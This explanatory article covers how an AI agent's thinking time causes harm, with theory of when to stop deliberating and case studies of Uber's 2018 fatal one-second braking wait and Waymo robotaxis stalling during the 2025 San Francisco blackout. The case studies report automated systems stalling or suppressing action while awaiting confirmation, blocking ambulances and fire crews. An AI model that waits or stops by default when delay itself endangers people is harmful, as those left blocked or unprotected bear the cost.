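# When an AI agent's thinking time creates risk: acting late and on stale observations

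## How time spent thinking can cause harm

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps. It works in a loop, observing its surroundings (through a camera image, a screenshot, or a page of server logs), reasoning about what to do, and then acting. Each action changes the surroundings and leads to a new observation. In many recent agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does the reasoning.

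Longer reasoning usually improves an agent's decisions, because the agent can compare more options and catch more of its own mistakes. Many language models can therefore run in either *thinking mode*, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, or *fast mode*, where it answers directly. But reasoning takes time, and in many settings the agent's surroundings keep changing while it thinks. A car moves closer, a price shifts, or a fault spreads from one server to the next. AI researchers studied this trade-off in the 1980s, and much of what they found applies to agents today.

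### The loop and its middle step

*Deliberation delay* is the time an agent spends reasoning, checking or asking before it acts. It includes time spent asking a person for permission and any wait that designers built in, such as the one-second wait before braking in the Uber test car of 2018. A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer reasoning means a longer delay. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds.

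The *observation-to-action gap* is the time between capturing the observation a decision is based on and carrying out the action. It is usually longer than the deliberation delay because it also includes sending the image over a network and moving the robot arm or the mouse pointer. If an agent spends two seconds thinking about an image that is already three seconds old, the deliberation delay is two seconds and the gap is at least five.

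Whether thinking time causes harm depends on *time pressure*, meaning how fast the environment changes compared with how fast the agent can reason. Twenty seconds of thinking makes no difference to an agent filling in a tax form, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 500 metres in that time.

The usual design of a language-model agent does not account for time pressure. The software around the model captures an observation, adds it to the model's input and waits for the reply. The model receives nothing new while it writes, so all of its reasoning is based on that snapshot. Developers carried this design over from chat, where a slow reply does little more than annoy the user. It also suits tasks such as editing a file that nobody else is changing.

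Researchers commonly test agents in programs that change only when the agent sends an action, and they score whether the agent finished the task, with no penalty for the time it spent thinking. This lets them repeat a run and compare a slow model with a fast one without the speed of a particular server affecting the result. But it also lets the agent think for as long as it likes and lose nothing except the cost of computing. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001), a survey of the older theory, uses the standard terms "static" for an environment that cannot change while an agent deliberates and "dynamic" for one that can. A high score in a static environment is weak evidence of how the same agent will do in a dynamic one.

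### Three ways delay does harm

Delay can lead an agent to act on a *stale observation*, which is an observation that no longer describes the world when the agent acts on it. This can happen even if the reasoning is flawless. For example, the agent may pick the right button on the screen it saw, but a different button is in that place by the time it clicks. The risk depends on the whole observation-to-action gap, so an agent with a slow network connection can have this problem even if it hardly thinks at all. One remedy is a *pre-action recheck*, in which the agent quickly checks, just before acting, that what its decision relied on still holds. This takes much less work than reasoning through the problem again, because the agent only has to confirm a few facts, such as that the button is still there or the price is still below the limit.

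Delay can also make an agent miss a deadline. When that happens, the system takes its *fallback action*, such as braking, staying idle or rejecting a sample. The loss is the difference in outcome between the fallback and the action the agent would have chosen. A missed deadline does little harm if the fallback is sensible, but if the fallback is bad, a decision that arrives a tenth of a second late is as useless as one that arrives an hour late. Designers choose the fallback in advance, often without much thought, and it becomes the system's policy for every case that takes too long.

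*Running harm* is damage that keeps growing until someone intervenes. For example, a faulty software update may go on corrupting records while an agent looks for the cause. Every second of delay adds damage, even if the agent's observation is still accurate and there is no deadline. The remedy is *containment*, a quick and preferably reversible step that limits damage before anyone knows its cause, such as switching off the update before investigating.

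It helps to distinguish these three kinds of harm because a fix for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Rechecking before acting protects against stale observations, but it adds to the deliberation delay, which leaves less time before a deadline and lets ongoing harm continue a little longer. A single delay can also cause two or all three kinds of harm.

### The value of a computation

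The classical answer to how long an agent should think treats thinking as an action like any other, with a benefit and a drawback. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), split the value of a computation into the value of the best action available to the agent, which tends to rise as the agent learns more, and the loss from computing, especially from delay. An agent should keep thinking only while the expected gain from a better action exceeds the added loss from computing.

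In his main example, a computer system monitors an intensive care patient whose breathing problems are developing quickly, and it must decide whether to advise a costly or dangerous treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The system can narrow down that probability by computing for longer, but, as Horvitz puts it, the patient is gasping for breath meanwhile. He multiplies the value of the answer by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the best time to stop is at its peak. After that, the answer keeps getting more precise but is worth less and less to the patient.

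Horvitz then changes only the urgency. Suppose the system has a second method that gives a rough answer sooner but improves more slowly later on. For the patient as first described, the slower, more thorough method is better. If the patient's oxygen drops to a critical level, the quick method is better. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computation can be better than both, even though either method would eventually find a better answer. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the logic and did not measure them in a hospital, so they show that the best method can change with urgency, but not at what point it changes. The same logic applies to choosing between thinking mode and fast mode. Neither is better in general, and an agent that always uses one of them will choose badly whenever the urgency changes enough.

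Russell and Wefald made the rule into a procedure in 1991, which Schut and Wooldridge set out step by step. At every moment the agent has a default action, meaning the best act it has found so far. (This differs from a fallback action, which runs if the agent delivers no decision at all.) It also has a set of computations it could perform next. The net value of a computation S is

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

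where Δ(S) is the estimated benefit of the computation, |S| is how long it takes, and TC is the cost of that much time. The benefit is the value of the action the agent would choose after the computation minus the value of its current default. The agent performs the computation with the highest expected net value, and repeats this until no computation has a positive one. Then it carries out the default action.

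Computation helps an agent only if it might change what the agent does. An agent that will brake whatever the object ahead turns out to be gains nothing by working out whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. Greater certainty about the object has no value for that decision, though it may look like progress to a designer reading the log, and the time spent gaining it is still lost.

It is hard to predict the benefit of a line of thought before thinking it, so Russell and Wefald judged each step as if the agent had to act right after it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analysed this shortcut in agents that can run simulated trials of their options, with a fixed penalty per trial, and found that it tends to make an agent stop thinking too early. Overturning a first choice often takes several pieces of evidence, and if no single piece could do it, each looks worthless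 when judged alone. The paper also proved that the ideal policy continues thinking whenever the one-step rule does, and sometimes continues where the one-step rule stops.

Hay and colleagues also proved that, under the ideal policy, the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the loss that one computation adds. If knowing everything would save 30 units of loss and each computation adds 1, the ideal policy runs at most 30 computations on average. Individual runs can be much longer. In some problems the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, and the ideal policy then has a small chance of running for a very long time. An agent that faces a real deadline needs to treat the remaining time as part of its situation, which the same framework allows.

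### Algorithms that can stop at any time

The rule for when to stop is of little use if stopping early leaves the agent with nothing. Dean and Boddy (1988) illustrated this problem in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* with a robot beside a conveyor belt. Somebody behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies with the belt's speed and the number of objects on it. In such problems, they wrote, "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all".

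Many procedures need a fixed amount of time and return nothing until they finish. If the robot has to act sooner, it is left with a default reaction. Dean and Boddy argued that such procedures work well only where the available time hardly varies, or where the procedure is quick compared with the time the robot usually has. For everything else they proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can pause and resume with almost no overhead, return an answer whenever the system interrupts them, and give answers that improve with time in a well-behaved way. For example, a route planner can start with any route that visits all the stops, then keep swapping stops to shorten it, so that it always has a usable route.

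If the designers know how quickly each answer improves with more thinking, the robot can also divide its time among several objects. When each extra moment of thinking improves an answer less than the last, a nearly optimal plan is to give each small slice of time to the decision that would gain most from it, skipping any whose deadline has passed.

A language model in thinking mode, as people usually run it, is closer to the fixed-time procedure than to the anytime algorithm, because it outputs an action only after reasoning. If software cuts the model off halfway, it gets only unfinished reasoning, and the fallback action runs unless the software can force an answer from that reasoning. An agent can get some of the benefit of an anytime algorithm by first producing a quick answer in fast mode, then replacing it if a better one arrives in time.

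Most of Dean and Boddy's analysis assumes that more thinking never makes an answer worse, but they pointed out that this fails when the world changes and makes earlier observations obsolete. They considered a robot that takes one set of sensor readings and has to work from those readings until a predicted event arrives. The earlier it takes the readings, the more time it has to think, but the older the data are when the event arrives. They suggested treating the quality of the response as dependent on both thinking time and the age of the readings, and balancing the two. They set aside the general question of when to observe again as far too complex for the paper. Most language-model agents settle that question by default, because they observe once at the start of each step and then think.

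### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no real system. Suppose a wrong act costs 100, and the chance of error after t seconds of thinking is 0.3·e^(−t/5). An agent that acts at once is wrong 30% of the time and has an expected loss of 30. The chance of error falls quickly at first and more slowly later, reaching about 5% after nine seconds. Suppose also that waiting costs 1 per second, as it would with a mild running harm. The expected loss is then

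L(t) = 30·e^(−t/5) + t

After t seconds, thinking reduces the first term by 6·e^(−t/5) per second and increases the second by 1 per second. The best time to act is when the two rates are equal, at t = 5·ln 6, or about 9.0 seconds. The expected loss is then about 14, less than half its starting value.

If waiting causes at least 6 units of harm per second, the agent should act at once. Thinking prevents at most 6 units per second, and only at the very beginning, so any delay to think does more harm than the thinking prevents. Containing the problem first can make thinking worthwhile. If a quick step reduces the ongoing harm from 6 units per second to 1, the agent can usefully spend nine seconds thinking about the underlying problem, instead of none.

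In the next case, the waiting cost is 1 again, but the observation can go stale. Each second there is a 2% chance that the situation changes in a way that matters, and acting on the old observation then costs 100. This adds a third term, 100·(1 − e^(−0.02t)), and the best thinking time falls to about 3.7 seconds.

| Seconds of thinking | Chance of error | Expected loss, waiting cost only | Expected loss, observation can go stale |
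|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| 3.7 | 14% | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| 6 | 9% | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 5% | 14.0 | 30.4 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 16.5 | 42.4 |

Nine seconds was the best choice before staleness was included. With staleness, it is slightly worse than not thinking at all, about 30.4 against 30, even though the agent reasons just as well. A developer who measured only the chance of error would see it fall from 30% to 5% and conclude that the extra time was worthwhile. The table also shows that the exact second matters little near the best time. Any time between two and six seconds gives a result within about 1 of the lowest value, while fifteen seconds gives one 17 higher.

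Unlike staleness, a deadline adds its loss all at once. With a six-second deadline and no staleness, the loss is still falling when time runs out, so the agent should think for nearly all six seconds and then act. If it misses the deadline, the loss jumps to that of the fallback action.

The example assumes that the error falls smoothly and never rises, although in practice an agent can reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one. It also assumes that the costs per second stay constant, which Hay and colleagues call a simplification in their own model. Finally, it assumes that the agent fixes its thinking time in advance and doesn't check for changes while it thinks. If the agent rechecked before acting, it would often detect the change and spend time on another round of thinking instead of losing 100.

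The losses also add up, so an agent that reasons badly about a stale observation loses 200. If it can lose the 100 only once, nine seconds of thinking leads to a loss of about 29.6, which is again slightly better than acting at once. The best thinking time barely changes, from 3.7 seconds to 3.8. Horvitz's discount factor combines the quantities differently and gives a different stopping point. Under it, the agent should stop when the value of its answer grows by a smaller percentage per second than the discount takes away.

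A real agent rarely knows any of these numbers. Developers can estimate how the chance of error changes with thinking time for a task the agent has done thousands of times, and the older theory relied on such records. Dean and Boddy assumed a known curve of improvement for every type of event, and Horvitz proposed that physicians state in advance how fast an answer loses value in each class of emergency. But a general-purpose agent often meets a task for the first time, with no record of how much an extra ten seconds of thinking helps. The harm from each second of delay is even harder to estimate, since it depends on facts the agent can't see, such as how many customers a fault is affecting. The rate at which observations go stale varies from one minute to the next, and in many settings nobody has told the agent that there is a deadline.

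## The Uber test car of 2018: a one-second wait before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. When it eventually identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a wait to guard against false alarms.

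The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software is long out of date, but the record is detailed enough to separate the effect of the one-second wait from the other failures.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object was heading. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as standing still.

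| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
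| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
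| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching an intersection where it was due to turn right, not because of Herzberg.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a stationary object that had just appeared. If the label lasted long enough for the software to work out a direction, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. Her successive positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, whatever its label. The observations were not stale, because the sensors supplied fresh data throughout, but the software had discarded the history it needed to interpret them.

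The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but that label might not have helped much. It assigned no expected goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing, although it could predict their path from their movement if their label stayed the same for long enough.

### Why the software waited

Uber called the wait "action suppression". It applied only in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking at more than 5 metres per second cubed. For one second, the software suppressed its planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber introduced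 the wait because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

That fear was reasonable. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may not stop in time. Excluding the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so the figure does not show that false alarms caused them. Comfort was also a consideration. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software brakes hard without need more often. Lee also reported that Uber was rushing to offer rides to paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year.

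A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, F the harm from a needless emergency stop, and D the extra harm from braking a second late for a real hazard. If a second of checking exposes every false alarm, waiting is better when

(1 − p)·F > p·D

Suppose, for illustration, that 99 in 100 alarms are false. Waiting is then better as long as a late reaction does less than 99 times the harm of a needless stop. A pedestrian's death can easily be more than 99 times as harmful as a rear-end bump. The car will also still brake for some false alarms after checking for a second, which further weakens the case for waiting.

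The harm from a late reaction also depends on how much time is left. Uber's one-second wait applied only when moderate braking was no longer enough, which is when a second matters most. In Tempe, the wait took up five-sixths of the time left before impact.

The operator was supposed to be the safeguard during that second, but the software alerted her only when the wait ended, a fifth of a second before the impact.

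### What a second of braking could have done

The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph (about 70 to 65 km/h) during the one-second wait, so it travelled about 18.7 metres. It covered another 3.6 metres before the impact. Herzberg was therefore about 22.3 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needs 20.7 metres to stop from 43.2 mph, so immediate full braking would have stopped it about 1.6 metres short of her. That margin is too thin to rely on, because the car covers 1.6 metres in less than a tenth of a second and brakes take time to build up force. The table below gives the approximate speed the car would have had at the point of impact under different assumptions, all with the response starting 1.2 seconds before the actual collision.

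| Response | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Full braking (0.92 g), immediately | Stops just short |
| Full braking after a 0.2-second lag | 14 mph |
| Uber's maximum braking (0.71 g), immediately | 17 to 18 mph |
| Uber's maximum braking, built up at Uber's permitted rate | 30 to 35 mph |
| Actual outcome, with the wait | 39 mph |

The range in the fourth row depends on whether the braking builds up from zero or from the gentle slowing already under way. The calculation leaves out Herzberg's movement, though a slower car would have arrived later and given her more time to get clear.

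The wait greatly reduced what full braking could have achieved. If the car had braked fully only after the wait, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 36 mph. But Uber's software would not have braked fully even without the wait. When its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. This fallback would have applied in Tempe with or without the wait, because the permitted braking could not have stopped the car in 22.3 metres.

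Removing only the wait would therefore have brought the alert and the gradual slowdown forward by one second, which might have taken a few miles an hour off the impact speed. The operator looked up about a second before the collision anyway, so an earlier alert would have helped her very little. Removing only the limits on braking would also have achieved little, as the figure of 36 mph shows. Uber had to change both to make a large difference in those last 1.2 seconds.

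### How much the other causes mattered

The late recognition of the hazard contributed more to the crash than the wait did. Under Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was that far from Herzberg about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software had already been tracking her for more than three seconds. If the software had predicted her path by then, braking within those limits would have been enough and the wait would never have started.

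The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched it off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of her movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. It hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

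The operator could also have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five seconds, starting about six seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Such a driver would have had slightly longer than that, because the estimate allows 2.1 seconds for stopping, as if the car kept its full speed while braking.

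The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, but not the wait. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the wait with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because this left the operator as almost the only protection.

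In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green agrees with the NTSB that people inevitably lose vigilance after many uneventful trips, but argues that it contradicted itself by blaming the operator first and Uber second. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Green's objection also matters for the one-second wait, because Uber could justify delaying braking only if somebody was ready to brake.

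### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December. By then the company had shortened the one-second wait in stages and then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact, and it could build up braking four times as fast. On the same assumptions as before, those changes would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 22 or 23 mph, even if the car had recognized the hazard no earlier.

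Uber also updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It changed the frequency of its radar so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car, having cut the crew to one the previous autumn, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

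Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar case.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing the wait had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, which suggests that better software can make such a wait unnecessary. But Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, and had made many other changes at the same time. Its experience does not show how many false alarms the old software would have produced on faster roads without the wait.

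### How a current system divides the work

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, keeps slow reasoning out of the moment-to-moment control of its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. The other is a vision-language model, which uses knowledge learned from text and pictures to interpret rare situations. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo also trains smaller models to imitate its largest ones, which are too big to make real-time decisions on board.

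Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control". The fast component can therefore respond to a child stepping into the road without waiting for the vision-language model to interpret the scene. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave a similar example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

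Waymo's cars have a separate onboard safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. Waymo describes this check as a way to stop the car from continuing on a dangerous path, whereas Uber's check delayed braking until the software had confirmed the danger. Such a check can still wrongly block a safe path and make the car brake or swerve needlessly. Neither of Waymo's posts gives a reaction time in figures or the rate of these false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how the company balances needless braking against late braking.

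## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of 2025: waiting for confirmation

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. But a car sometimes first sent a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it could go, and stood still until somebody answered. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars were blocking buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

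Uber's test car waited a fixed one second before braking, while a Waymo car's wait depended on how many other cars had sent requests at the same time.

### What the check was for

A Waymo car that is uncertain how to proceed contacts a remote assistance agent, who advises it but does not drive it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained that the agent signals the safest action and the car then usually proceeds. The wait for that signal is part of the car's deliberation delay.

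Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The precaution makes sense for a single car. If the software mistakes a working signal for a dark one, for example, the car could pull out in front of traffic that has a green light. Preventing that takes only a few seconds of a person's attention.

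The remote agent can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and contacted a remote agent. The agent gave it incorrect information, and the car then drove past the bus. *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, cites an NTSB investigation for these details.

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. That ratio can work as long as cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet the same problem within the same hour.

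### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The most detailed records are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the regulator's questions about the stopped cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments recorded. The timeline below also draws on the power company's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025) and the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

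| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins; it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services |
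| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew; one dispatcher is still on hold at 5:53 pm |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of obstructing cars reach their peak |
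| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026.

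Waymo cautions that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there were at most about 23 long stops for every 100 crossings. The figure for stops at dark signals is lower, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative declined to say how many there were at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count three weeks later. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total is at least 53 hours and could be much higher.

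The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city believes it undercounted the incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency, but it admits that it can't easily separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout.

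The backlog of requests does not explain why cars were already stuck earlier in the afternoon. Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 pm, but firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 pm and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm. Something else must have stopped those cars, and Waymo does not identify it in its filing. In the first days, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff. In its later accounts, Waymo mentions only the surge.

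### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how quickly staff answered them, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose staff can clear 20 requests a minute. As long as cars send 15 a minute, most get a quick answer. If a blackout raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes if staff answer them in order. With λ requests arriving and μ answered per minute, the wait after t minutes is

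W = (λ − μ)·t / μ

Demand has only doubled, and staff are working as fast as before, but the wait has grown from seconds to a quarter of an hour. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 15 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need an hour to clear it. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Another is that the cars still had to get through dark intersections to reach a depot or parking place.

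The backlog can't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose 829 cars together send 30 requests a minute when they are all moving, and staff clear 20 a minute. The backlog levels off when about 276 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped and waiting, because the cars still moving send only about 20 requests a minute. The wait is then about 14 minutes.

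Handling the queue poorly can lengthen the delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests during a surge. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests strictly in order may clear a car while the one in front is still waiting. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on the emergency hotline, so the fire department had no quick way to get the most urgent cars moved first.

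Waymo could reduce the backlog more by answering many requests at once than by hiring more agents. In this example, it would need 50% more agents just to stop the backlog growing. Most of the 300 cars need to be told whether the power is out in their area. A single message to all of them could remove most of the queue, leaving the agents free for unusual intersections, such as those where a police officer is directing traffic.

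### When stopping is a safe fallback

Stopping is a natural fallback because a stationary car can't run anyone over. It usually works well for one car on an ordinary day, since other drivers can go around and an answer or a recovery crew arrives before the car causes much disruption. But even one car can hold up traffic from every direction if it stops in the middle of an intersection instead of at the kerb.

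A *minimal risk condition* is the stable state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the industry standard that defines this term to set a minimum for what counts as one. He argues that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, may not deserve to be called "level 4", the category for cars that can handle their own failures without a driver.

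When many cars stop at once, the harm grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose a road has two lanes in one direction, and a stopped car blocks each lane 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both lanes are then blocked 0.25% of the time. If a blackout raises the 5% to 30%, both are blocked 9% of the time, so a sixfold increase in stops makes full closures 36 times as common. Real stops cluster at the same dark signals, so they are not independent. On the night of the blackout, Mission Local (2025) reported groups of two, three and as many as five stalled Waymo cars at corners across the city.

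The timing also made each stopped car more harmful. The blackout that stopped the cars also trapped people in lifts and set off building alarms, which created more work for the emergency services. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department took 58% more. Waymo had chosen the fallback for a car with a brief, isolated problem, but it was now running in hundreds of places on an evening when the city especially needed clear roads.

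The alternatives have risks too. A car that pulls over needs a free space at the kerb, and one that crosses without an answer might hit somebody. One option is to limit the wait. The check is worth making when

p·D > c·w

where p is the chance that it prevents a wrong crossing, D is the harm such a crossing would do, c is the harm from each minute of standing still, and w is the wait in minutes. When the wait grows from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, the right-hand side becomes 30 times as large, and in gridlock c rises as well. A car could therefore wait for an answer for a short time and then either pull over or cross as at a four-way stop, depending on which is safer at that intersection.

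### Unusual event or poor management

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

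Waymo calls the blackout a novel challenge. It told the regulator that its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and had no notable difficulty with them in the first hours. At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to suspend the service around the time it became clear that the power company had been too optimistic about when it would restore power.

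The timeline supports Koopman. The surge in requests came nearly four hours after the main outage began, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. Waymo also had an earlier warning about its hotline. During another city emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. But suspending the service earlier would have left people without rides while some trains weren't running, and the cars would still have had to cross dark intersections on their way back.

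William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the human check, arguing that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without it. Whether he is right depends largely on how often a human agent stops a car from making a dangerous crossing, a figure Waymo has not released. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

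### What Waymo changed

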